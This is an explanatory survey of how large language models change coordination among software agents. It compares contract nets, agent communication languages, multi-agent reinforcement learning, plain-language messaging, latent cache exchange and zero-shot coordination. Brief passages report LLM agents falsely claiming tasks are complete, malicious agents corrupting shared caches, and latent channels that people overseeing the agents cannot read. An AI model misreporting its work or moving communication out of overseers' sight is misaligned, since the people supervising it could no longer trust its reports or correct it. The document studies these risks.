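# Which abilities of large language models let groups of agents coordinate

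## What groups of software agents could do before language models

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that share an environment, so each program's actions affect what the others can or should do. Research on these systems began at the end of the 1970s, and by the mid-1990s it was an established branch of artificial intelligence with its own theory and programming tools. Since about 2023, much of the new work has built each program around a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, such a model can follow instructions, hold a conversation and write code. Groups of programs built this way can often start work from a written description of the task. How much of this is new depends on what the older groups could do and what their designers had to supply first.

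An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The surroundings may be a warehouse, a computer game or a company's database. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that an agent must have according to the classic literature: autonomy (nobody directs each step), reactivity (it responds in time to changes), pro-activeness (it takes the initiative towards its goal) and social ability (it interacts with other agents). Before language models, agents followed hand-written rules, searched for plans or learned by trial and reward. An LLM agent is one whose decisions come from a large language model.

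A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Developers surround it with a scaffold, the code and prompts that give the model a role, tools such as web search, a memory and channels for messages to other agents. When a group of LLM agents divides its work well, this may be due to the model or to a line of ordinary code in the scaffold that assigns job three to agent three.

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If three workers need the same machine, they depend on a shared resource, which they can allocate by first come, first served, fixed time slots, a manager's decision or bidding. If one job has to finish before another starts, somebody must set the order or notify the next worker. Dependencies can also be helpful. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) gives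 the example of an agent that cleans the whole house and so saves another from cleaning the kitchen. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers rivals as well as partners, and it doesn't require them to communicate with or understand each other, so it includes a traffic light coordinating drivers who never speak.

### The contract net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) uses a kind of tendering to match tasks with processors, or nodes, in a network with no central controller and no shared memory. A node with a task has to find a suitable idle node, while idle nodes search for tasks.

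The node with the task becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement that gives the type of task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Every other node checks whether it is eligible and ranks the announcement against the others it has received. When a node is idle, it bids on one of the announced tasks. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor, does the work and reports the result. A contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces, becoming their manager.

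Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25, which has computing power but no sensors, announces a task of type "signal". It restricts bidding to nodes in its own area that have a sensor, and asks for each bidder's position and the name and type of every sensor. Node 42 bids with three sensors, and node 25 awards it the contract and specifies two of the three. The protocol can match two nodes without either having the other's selection criteria. A sensor node selects the nearest manager, because short links cause fewer communication problems, while a manager selects contractors that cover the area with a mixture of sensor types.

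The arrangement was robust because no single node could block the negotiation by failing, and a manager that detected that a contractor had failed could announce the task again. A new node could join by receiving announcements and bidding. It could even take on a type of task that was new to it, because its bid could request a missing procedure and the manager would send the code with the award. Smith's example of such a procedure is the Fourier transform, a standard way to analyse a signal.

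But someone had to write that code beforehand. The protocol fixed which slots a message had, and Smith called filling them for a given field "the difficult task of the user". The user added terms such as SENSOR to the nodes' common language. For each type of task, the user also wrote procedures for ranking announcements and judging bids, or accepted the system's defaults. Smith thought the method best suited problems that break into fairly independent parts, which the nodes can work on with little further contact. When the parts keep affecting one another, awarding tasks at the start leaves much of the coordination still to be done.

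### Messages with agreed meanings

The contract net covered one kind of interaction. In the 1990s researchers tried to standardise agents' messages in general by developing agent communication languages. The best known are KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, and FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Both borrow from speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated an utterance as an action such as informing, requesting or promising. In ordinary speech the listener has to work out which action the speaker intends. For example, "The window is open" may be a report, a complaint or a request to close it. An agent communication language states the action explicitly by giving every message a label, called a performative.

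In one of FIPA's published sample messages, agent *i* accepts agent *j*'s offer to stream a film. The message has these parts:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| performative | accept-proposal | *i* accepts an earlier offer |
| sender | i | the agent that accepts |
| receiver | j | the agent that made the offer |
| in-reply-to | bid089 | the label of the offer in question |
| content, first part | action j (stream-content movie1234 19) | *j* is to stream film movie1234 to channel 19 |
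| content, second part | B j (ready customer78) | the condition: *j* believes that customer78 is ready |
| language | FIPA-SL | the formal language of the content |

The standard FIPA (2002) adopted has thirteen such fields, and only the performative is required. One optional field names an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the symbols in the content. The film message omits this field, which the standard permits when the agents already share an ontology. The message therefore doesn't define "stream-content" or "ready" for *j*; the programmers of *i* and *j* settled the meanings beforehand. An agent that cannot process part of a message may answer "not-understood", and the programmers also decide what happens next.

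Developers also had to plan the order of messages in advance. FIPA's message types include a call for proposals, a proposal and an acceptance, so developers could write the contract net as a fixed sequence of these messages. FIPA called it "an extremely ambitious undertaking" to let agents converse without such a sequence, relying only on the meaning of each message.

In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin tried to define what each KQML performative commits an agent to. Before agent A sends the question *ask-if*, A must want to know whether B holds a statement true, and must know that B intends to process such questions, normally because B has advertised the service. After B replies with *tell*, A knows that B believes the statement, but A need not believe it. These definitions describe how a program should behave but cannot enforce that behavior.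 Labrou and Finin expected the application programmer to write code for every performative, and they conceded that processing a message did not guarantee that the code conformed to the definition.

### Agents that learned together

Tendering and formal messages both need a designer who knows in advance what the agents should tell one another. Reinforcement learning needs less of this: an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earn more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together in this way. When they share a goal, researchers usually state the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which consists of

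(*I*, *S*, *b*₀, {*Aᵢ*}, *T*, *R*, {*Ωᵢ*}, *O*, *h*).

Here *I* is the set of agents, *S* the set of states the world can be in, and *b*₀ the probabilities of the starting states. At each of *h* steps every agent *i* picks an action from its own set *Aᵢ*. The joint action *a* moves the world from state *s* to *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the whole group receives one reward, *R*(*s*, *a*). Each agent then gets a private observation from its set *Ωᵢ*; the function *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) gives the probability of each combination of observations. A policy *πᵢ* tells agent *i* what to do after every possible history of its own observations. The problem is to find the set of policies that makes the expected total reward,

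E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(*s*ₕ₋₁, *a*ₕ₋₁) ],

as large as possible.

Each agent must act only on what it has seen itself, but its best action depends on what the others have seen and will do. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two possible observations and five steps, an agent can find itself in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. If it has two possible actions in each, it has 2³¹ plans, about two billion, and a pair of agents has 2⁶², more than four billion billion. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, even for two agents. Trial-and-error learning avoids this difficulty by accepting good plans instead of requiring the best ones. Often, the training program has access to everything that happens to all the agents,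 but the trained agents act only on their own observations.

Communication fits into the same framework, because a message is an action whose only effect is on what another agent observes. Messages have no meaning at the start of training. The simplest case is the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees one of *n* objects and sends one of *n* symbols. A receiver sees only the symbol and picks an object, and both earn a point if the receiver picks the right one. The agents act at random at first, but choices that earn points become more frequent until the two share a code. In 2016 Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained neural networks to invent signals for harder puzzles, including a riddle in which prisoners can communicate only through a single light switch.

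Earlier agents could therefore develop a means of communication that nobody had designed, but the code they settled on was arbitrary. Five objects can be paired with five symbols in 120 ways (*n*!, or *n* factorial, for *n* objects), and each pairing works equally well as a code. If two separate training runs each settle on a code at random, a sender from one and a receiver from the other will agree on one object in five on average, which is no better than guessing. This failure appears in cross-play tests, which pair agents with independently made partners, but not in self-play tests, where agents work with copies of themselves.

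### Where the older methods worked and where they stopped

These systems worked very well within their limits. In auctions the rules are fixed and the goods have prices, so programs can bid without conversing, and online advertising exchanges have long run automated auctions that finish in a fraction of a second. Researchers also designed protocols for bargaining between agents, with mathematical guarantees of fairness. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, some of these protocols let an agent give its own program code to the other side with a guarantee that the other side could not profit from it. In logistics, Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, ran fleets of hundreds of robots that carried shelves to human packers.

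The best-known results from training agents to work together came from games. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. The agents ran copies of one neural network and could not send each other messages. They learned teamwork through about ten months of training, in which the network mostly played against itself. This training prepared them for only a narrow version of the game, with a pool of 17 of its 117 characters, and the developers would have had to train the system further to add more.

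All the older methods depended on preparation in this way. A contract net could not handle a type of task for which no one had written the procedures. Agents with a formal language could not communicate about anything outside their ontology. Bădică and colleagues call these languages clear, predictable and fast, but also brittle, because every agent must share the vocabulary and follow the protocol; they consider FIPA's attempt to standardise the field a failure. Trained agents failed when they met unfamiliar partners or when the rules changed. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists long training, the need for large amounts of data and weak generalisation as the persistent problems of reinforcement learning. The paper is referring to single agents, but agents in a group have the same problems and must also learn how their partners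 behave.

People also had trouble instructing the agents. A human assistant who books a flight from London to Delhi knows without asking that a nine-hour stopover in Moscow is not worth a saving of £10. Wooldridge and colleagues, who use this example, regard the difficulty of conveying such preferences as one of four reasons why agents never became a standard way to build software. The others are the poor language abilities of early programs, weak computers, and agent platforms that ignored how developers actually work. Three of the paper's five authors work for Fetch.ai, which offers its own agent platform, so they have an interest in stressing good platforms. But weak computers and unsuitable platforms have little to do with what agents can do in principle, so the fact that few firms used multi-agent systems before 2020 is poor evidence that the systems lacked the necessary abilities.

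### What "uniquely" can mean

The claim that language models give groups of agents some unique ability can be read in at least three ways. The strongest reading is that earlier agents lacked the ability entirely. A middle reading is that they had it, but only after someone had engineered or trained them for each task. The weakest is that they had it but needed more resources to use it.

The strongest reading is a distinct claim only for open-ended sets of tasks, ones that the designers have not seen when they finish the agents. Suppose an LLM agent understands a request to "stream the film once the kids are in bed". An engineer in 2002 could have added a symbol for that condition to the ontology, and could have done the same for almost any other single request, but not for all of them. For a task fixed in advance, the strongest reading usually amounts to the middle one.

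Whether LLM agents are cheaper than earlier agents can depend on how many times a task is run. If earlier agents cost *F* to prepare for a task and *c* for each run, and LLM agents cost less to prepare, *f*, but more to run, *d*, then LLM agents are cheaper overall as long as the number of runs stays below (*F* − *f*)/(*d* − *c*). If preparation saves $50,000 and each run costs 50 cents more, the totals are equal at 100,000 runs, so LLM agents could be cheaper for a one-off job but more expensive for a million identical auctions. Bădică and colleagues treat it as an open question whether thousands of agents that converse in prose can match the efficiency of short formal messages.

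Researchers who know the older field disagree about which reading is right. Bădică and colleagues agree with those who regard "agentic AI" as a new label for an old subject, with few fundamentally new ideas. Yet they also credit natural language with a flexibility that formal messages never had, which supports at least the middle reading. In 2025 they noted that experiments had not yet shown that a prompt to "work together" reliably produces cooperation. Wooldridge and colleagues are scathing about recent agent frameworks, most of which they consider simple automation scripts. But they say that people can now, for the first time, instruct agents with the full expressive power of natural language, which supports the strong reading for that one ability. Xi and colleagues see the gain in generality, because a language model can move from one task to another without any change to its parameters,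 while a reinforcement learner has to be trained again.

### How to test the claim

The most direct test is to give both kinds of agent the same task, information and tools, and to record the preparation each needed, the cost of each run and the final score. If the earlier agents can match the LLM agents' score after a month of engineering, the strong reading is false for that task and the middle reading holds. If they can match it after a change to a settings file, the only remaining difference is cost. A low score for the earlier agents shows less, because it may only mean that nobody put much effort into preparing them.

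The designers should also finish their agents before they learn of the task. Otherwise, the comparison measures their engineering. A language model's training text may already contain the task and its solution, but using tasks with newly invented rules reduces that risk.

Another test removes one ability from a group of LLM agents and leaves the rest in place. The experimenter can cut the message channel, replace free text with a few fixed symbols, erase the agents' memory or assign the work at random. If the group scores as well as before, its success did not depend on the missing ability. Both versions of the group have to use the same amount of computation, because agents that exchange messages also produce and read more text, which alone may improve their answers. The test shows what a group of LLM agents relies on, but not what it can do that earlier agents could not. For example, LLM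 agents may depend heavily on conversation to divide their work, but a contract net divides work without conversation in the ordinary sense.

When nobody knows what a good score would be, a group of agents can be compared with a group of people. This is the easiest of these tests to misread, because agents can match people's scores without coordinating as people do. Human Dota players talk throughout a match, and OpenAI Five beat them without talking. The result shows strong play but is little evidence of whether the agents planned together as people do. To find that out, an experimenter has to disturb both groups, for instance by replacing a member with a stranger or changing a rule halfway through, and then see whether they make similar mistakes and recover in similar ways. A human-like process may not even be desirable. Bădică and colleagues ask whether agents that negotiate like people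 would reach better agreements, or whether agents without the human factor would reach them sooner and do better.

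## Natural language as a common medium between agents

LLM agents usually write to each other in ordinary sentences instead of formal agent languages such as KQML or FIPA-ACL. Agents from different developers can do this without first agreeing on a vocabulary, because their models learned the language from human text. How much this helps them coordinate depends on what the receiving agent does with a message.

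### How a message changes the next action

Suppose a courier firm's agent has to tell a bakery's agent that an order will be late. The courier's model writes the message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The scaffold then copies the finished text into the bakery agent's context, which is all the text its model uses to produce its next output. The context normally also contains the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, earlier messages and recent tool results.

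The bakery's model receives only the words of the message, which it splits into tokens again and processes from its first layer. *KVMARK* (2026) notes that this kind of exchange discards everything the sender's model computed internally while writing the message.

The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token and writes an action, such as a command to a tool, by choosing one token after another. A message *m* changes the probability of an action *a* from P(*a* | *c*) to P(*a* | *c*, *m*), where *c* is the rest of the context. For example, a message about a delay makes a command to notify the customer more likely and a command to mark the order as delivered less likely, even though no rule links the message to either command.

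The exchange does not change the model's parameters, so the bakery's agent can take the delay into account only while the scaffold keeps the text in the context, in a summary, or in a file the agent can search. If the scaffold deletes old messages to make room, the agent will act as though the message had never arrived.

### A late delivery in two languages

Now suppose the order is late because a bridge is closed. In the formal version, the two firms' programmers have agreed on an ontology with a term for a delayed order, a number of minutes and three possible reasons: traffic, weather and breakdown. The courier can send an *inform* message with the content

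(delayed order417 40 traffic).

There is no term for a closed bridge, and every workaround causes problems. If the courier's program puts "bridge-closed" in the last position, the bakery's program cannot process the message and replies "not-understood". Unless a programmer planned for that reply, the exchange stops there. If the courier's program uses "traffic" as the nearest term, the bakery's program accepts the message but treats the problem as traffic. Its rule for traffic may be to send the next order by the same road half an hour later, so orders 418 and 419 would also end up at the closed bridge. If the courier's program leaves out the reason, the bakery receives information only about order 417.

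A courier's agent can write to a bakery's agent in plain English: "Order 417 will be about 40 minutes late. The Mill Road bridge is closed to lorries until six, but vans can still cross." The bakery's LLM agent, which has the afternoon's orders in its context, can work out that order 418 would take the same bridge, book a van for it and warn the customer waiting for order 417. It can do this without anyone having defined "closed to lorries" or written a rule that connects bridges with vans.

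The formal message could have carried the same English sentence as a string of characters, but a rule-based receiver would have had no code for acting on it. The main change with language models is therefore that the receiver can act on such a sentence.

The English version can also fail. "Until six" could mean six this evening or six tomorrow morning, and the bakery's agent may pick one without asking. A language model's errors are harder to notice than the formal program's, because the model nearly always produces some interpretation, while the program stops at a term it doesn't know.

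### Agreeing on a format during the exchange

Running a language model for every routine message is wasteful. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, in which agents begin in plain language and agree on a stricter format once their exchanges become repetitive.

The agents write the agreed format down in a protocol document, a text that explains the fields of a message. They identify the document by its hash, a short code calculated from the text, so no central authority has to assign names. Each later message contains the hash, the body of the request and at least one address where the receiver can download the document. If the receiver already has a program for this format, it runs that program without using its language model. Otherwise the model reads the document and answers the request itself, and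 it can write a program if similar requests keep coming. When a program fails, the agents go back to natural language.

In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company asked a weather agent for forecasts. After a few rounds of negotiation, they agreed that each request would give a location and a date, and each reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and the conditions as sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Negotiating the format and writing programs to handle it cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in plain language cost 2 cents on average, so the format saved money by the third use. In a larger demonstration with 100 agents and 1,000 requests, Agora cost $7.67 and plain language alone cost $36.23. The agents worked out the formats themselves, though the researchers had connected them by hand.

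This partly answers Bădică and colleagues' question about whether conversing in prose is practical for large groups, since they can reserve prose for what is new or rare. But the agreed format has the same weakness as the old ontologies. The weather agents' format, for example, has no term for fog. If fog makes the program fail, the agents can negotiate a fifth condition without a programmer, which KQML agents could not do. But if the program classifies fog as "cloudy", nothing fails and the agents have no reason to renegotiate.

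### Why the new standards leave meaning open

Developers have adopted common standards for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects an agent to tools and data. A server publishes a list of functions, each with a description and a required input format, and the agent calls them with messages in a fixed layout. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how to reach it, and every task has an identifier and a status such as working, completed or failed.

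*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) illustrates the limits of these standards with a request to book a flight to Springfield. Under MCP, a booking function can require its destination to be text. "Springfield" passes that check, but the check cannot establish whether the traveller meant Illinois or Massachusetts, or whether both sides understand "book" to include payment. A2A allows the receiving agent to ask which Springfield before it acts, but the agent will ask only if its model detects the ambiguity, which the standard cannot ensure.

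Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols. Most specify in some detail how messages are sent and formatted, but only a few, including A2A and Agora, explicitly provide for clarification. The ratings are based on the published specifications, so they don't show how often agents misunderstand each other in practice. Leaving meaning open is partly deliberate, because a standard without a fixed vocabulary works with any tool someone can describe in a sentence. Each developer then has to settle what messages mean separately, in prompts and custom code.

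### The costs of talking

Plain-language messages can be ambiguous, and they also add to the amount each agent has to read. If ten agents each send a 200-token message to all the others, each agent has 1,800 new tokens to read and the group reads 18,000 in total. With twenty agents, the total is 76,000, more than four times as many. If the messages stay in the context, the agents' models also have to attend to them at every later step.

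Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that such overheads often grow faster than the benefit of working together. They propose judging a group by the ratio Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best a single agent can achieve with the same resources. A group that scores higher than one agent but uses ten times as many tokens may still have a Γ below 1.

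Plain language also doesn't guarantee sincerity. KQML defined *tell* but could not enforce the definition, and an English sentence has no such definition. Mert Cemri and colleagues found that LLM agents often describe a task as complete when they have not carried it out. The agents need not intend to deceive, since "the task is done" is a likely continuation of such a conversation. A receiver is safer looking up the order in the courier's database than relying on the message.

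### Messages that change nothing

Agents can also exchange informative messages that have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour.

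They trained pairs of reinforcement learners on a simple game. In each round both agents saw a new table of rewards, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues measured this link as the mutual information between message *m* and action *a*,

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*m*) ) ],

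which is zero when the message reveals nothing about the action. With two actions to choose from, it was 0.202.

Then they repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so no agent could receive any information. The link between the original messages and the sender's actions was practically the same, at 0.198. When they altered the messages given to the trained agents, the receiver's choice hardly changed in 89% of games with two actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. The messages seemed to announce the sender's actions because one neural network produced both, which made them correlated. With separate networks, the link fell to 0.028.

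A transcript in which agents announce their plans is therefore weak evidence that they are coordinating. A better test is to alter a message and see whether the receiver acts differently. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) did this with LLM agents by reversing the conclusion of an earlier agent's message while keeping its citations and step-by-step layout. The receiver's own evidence was unchanged, but its answer tended to follow the conclusion in the message. A stricter version changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it, and the effect was statistically significant in four of nine settings. LLM agents can thus have the opposite problem from Lowe's learners, and give up a correct answer because a message contradicts it.

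### The case against human language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that these troubles come from the medium. A language model represents a situation internally as lists of numbers that can vary continuously. To send a message, it has to convert this internal state into a sentence made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many different states lead to the same sentence, so the receiver can only estimate the original state. Zhou and colleagues sum the squared differences between the original states and the estimates over all the steps of a conversation, and argue that this total can never reach zero while agents use ordinary language. They also argue that the errors accumulate until the agents' plans diverge. They would replace sentences with structured messages built from the models' internal states.

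Converting a model's internal state into words loses information, but the lost information may not matter for coordination. When a courier's model tells a bakery that a bridge is closed, its internal state also reflects other wordings it might have used, which the bakery doesn't need. The total information lost therefore includes differences between internal states that may not affect what the agents do. Agents can also reduce errors during a conversation by asking questions or checking a database.

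Zhou and colleagues cite as evidence failures, such as false reports of completed work, in systems that communicated in words. Without a comparison with systems that used another medium, it is unclear whether the words or the models caused these failures. Zhou and colleagues also blame training, because predicting the next token does not teach a model to keep to one role in a group. If that is the cause, the same models would have the same trouble with any other medium.

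### Exchanging internal states

Several research groups have compared text with a more direct form of communication, in which one agent passes its KV cache or other internal states to another. Most language models are transformers, which calculate two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. The model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache, which serves as the model's short-term memory of a text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the main variants of this approach, some of which appear here beside ordinary text.

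| Method | What the sender passes on | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | the chosen words | any model that knows the language |
| Interlat | states from the model's last layer | a trained adapter |
| Cache-to-Cache (C2C) | its KV cache, which a trained network translates and merges with the receiver's | a translator trained for the two models |
| LatentMAS | its KV cache from all layers, including reasoning it never put into words | the same model as the sender |

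LatentMAS scored 2.8% higher than a text version on average over nine benchmarks, according to its developers. The gain in speed is clearer. In early experiments reported in *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), using a small adapter to send a compressed summary of the sender's cache was 8.5 times as fast as communicating by text.

A higher score doesn't show that the receiver used the sender's thoughts, for the reason Lowe and colleagues gave. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested whether it did in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong problem. In one set of tasks, the sender saw four invented facts, such as which of four made-up names belonged with the word "zevrlel". The receiver saw only the question and had to choose among the four names. With the right LatentMAS cache, the model Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly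 in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it got 23–25% right, about the rate of guessing, so the cache can clearly transmit information.

On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, the right cache made little difference. In tests with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues put an upper bound of 2.8 points on its advantage over a cache from another problem, which is the size of the gain claimed for LatentMAS. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Lowe and colleagues had warned that removing a message can make a network fail because its input looks unusual, even if the message contained nothing useful. In the test with invented facts, C2C's released translator showed no detectable transfer of the facts.

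Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, split the effect of a LatentMAS message into two parts. The first is the change in accuracy when the receiver gets a message about a different problem instead of no message, and the second is the further change when it gets the right one. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500), with these results in percentage points:

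| Model and benchmark | Whole effect | Message about another problem | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

More than half of the gain on the competition problems remained when the message was about something else. The samples were small, with 60 and 40 competition problems for the two models and a single run of each. The two audits also disagree about Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where Zhang and Emu attribute a gain of 5.17 points to the right message and Cheng and colleagues found an advantage of less than 2.8. Cheng and colleagues' figure deserves more weight because they used 500 problems in five runs, compared with 100 problems in three.

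These results support Zhou and colleagues on speed but give little support to the claim that communicating in words limits agents. If sentences lost much that mattered, the right cache should have helped more than it did. When the receiver needed the sender's facts, text was enough. Cheng and colleagues put the invented facts into the receiver's prompt as text, and Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, did better with the text (at least 499 of 500) than with the cache (about 85%). They caution that this was a check on the test, not a fair comparison of the two media. Most of the benchmarks are mathematics and quiz questions, so internal states might still help more in long tasks where agents keep adjusting to one another.

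Internal states are also much less portable than words. *Agent Primitives* (2026) tests only agents that run on the same model. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) combines the caches of models of different sizes without extra training, but the caches must have the same shape and both models must first process the same prompt. The courier and the bakery have different suppliers and different information, so they could not use either method, but they could still write to each other in English.

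### When people cannot read the exchange

If the bakery sends a lorry to a closed bridge, a person can find "until six" in the messages and see how the mistake arose. A cache contains only numbers, so an investigator would need access to the models and would have to run experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues to find out what it contributed.

Deliberate interference also becomes harder to spot. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies groups in which malicious agents pass on corrupted caches. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark for checking whether a cache was changed in transit, but a person cannot use the mark to learn what the cache contains or whether the sender was honest.

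When agents write to each other in plain language, a supervisor can read the same words the receiver got, although those words may misstate what the sender did or why. Zhou and colleagues accept that words have an irreplaceable advantage for oversight, and suggest keeping them for the people who supervise and repair the system while the agents exchange internal states among themselves. Those people would then be reading a translation, and someone would have to show that it matched what the agents had exchanged.

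## Working with an unfamiliar partner

The courier's agent and the bakery's agent could explain themselves in English before they acted, but agents can't always do that. Two self-driving cars from different companies may meet at a narrow gap with no way to communicate and a second or two to decide who goes first. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. An agent has to work with an independently made partner without earlier contact or joint training. The two designers may agree beforehand on a general method for building their agents, but not on what the agents should do in a particular task.

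### Why self-play produces poor partners

Designers usually train agents for a shared task by self-play. Agents trained this way often develop codes that unfamiliar partners don't share, as in Lewis's signalling game. Much of the evidence for this comes from the card game Hanabi.

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build a stack for each of five colours, placing cards in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they place, up to 25. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The players lose a life each time someone plays a wrong card, and the game ends when they have lost three.

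Because hints are scarce, agents learn to give them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that means "play your first card from the left". This is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works because everyone in the group makes the same choice.

Two scores separate skill from reliance on private codes. As Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define them, an agent *A* for a two-player game consists of a policy for each role, *A*₁ and *A*₂. If *J* is the expected total reward, the agent's self-play score is *J*(*A*₁, *A*₂). Its cross-play score with an independently trained agent *B* is

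½ [ *J*(*A*₁, *B*₂) + *J*(*B*₁, *A*₂) ],

the average over the two ways of assigning the roles. If the average cross-play score is far below the average self-play score, the agents depend on conventions that strangers do not share.

Agents can score far worse with an unfamiliar partner than with copies of themselves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

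### Other-play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn the full point with their copies. Strangers who each choose among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do far better with the 0.9 lever, which both can pick out because it is the only one with a different value.

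Other-play makes a learning program discover this for itself. Self-play searches for the policies that maximise *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂), while other-play maximises

E_φ [ *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) ],

where *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, *φ* can swap the nine equal levers among themselves, so an agent that relies on one of them usually misses its partner. The 0.9 lever always stays in place.

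In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the colour names separately for each agent at the start of every training game, so that one agent's blue might be the other's red. A code based on the word "blue" then fails during training, so the agents have to learn conventions that don't depend on particular colour names. Hu and colleagues also tried adding a task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable.

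| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents also became better partners for people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When two people played the same deck with different agents, the person with the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 cases and lower in three.

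Other-play removes only conventions that fail when the game's symmetries are shuffled, and its designers have to list those symmetries themselves. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents in three-player Hanabi still scored much lower in cross-play (17.36 points) than in self-play (23.98).

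The unfamiliar partners in these tests were also fairly similar, because one team had programmed them all. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this similarity had inflated the results by varying the details of the training program, as separate teams might. They trained agents for another cooperative game, Yokai, using 22 versions of the program, and kept the 11 versions that played competently with themselves. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, so the differences in programming did no measurable harm. The check covered one game, and all the agents still used other-play.

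### Starting from a description

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better with a different method. The proof assumes that the options have no meaningful names, but people rely heavily on meaningful names. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York would go to meet, and called the places that stand out as obvious choices focal points. A reinforcement learner that receives the levers only as numbered actions has few focal points to use, but an LLM agent reads a description, which may mention that one lever has a big red arrow on it.

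The description also lets an LLM agent start without training for the task. An early test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. In the thesis *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe (2023) gave GPT-4 a written description of the rules and, at each turn, of the kitchen. Two copies of this agent, called LLM-Co, played together for 400 time steps. Agashe compared their scores with the scores of reinforcement learners that had trained in the same kitchens, either by self-play or in a population of varied agents.

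| Kitchen | Self-play training | Population training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 216.9 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 167.2 | 190.1 | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 173.8 | 180 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 169.5 | 200 |
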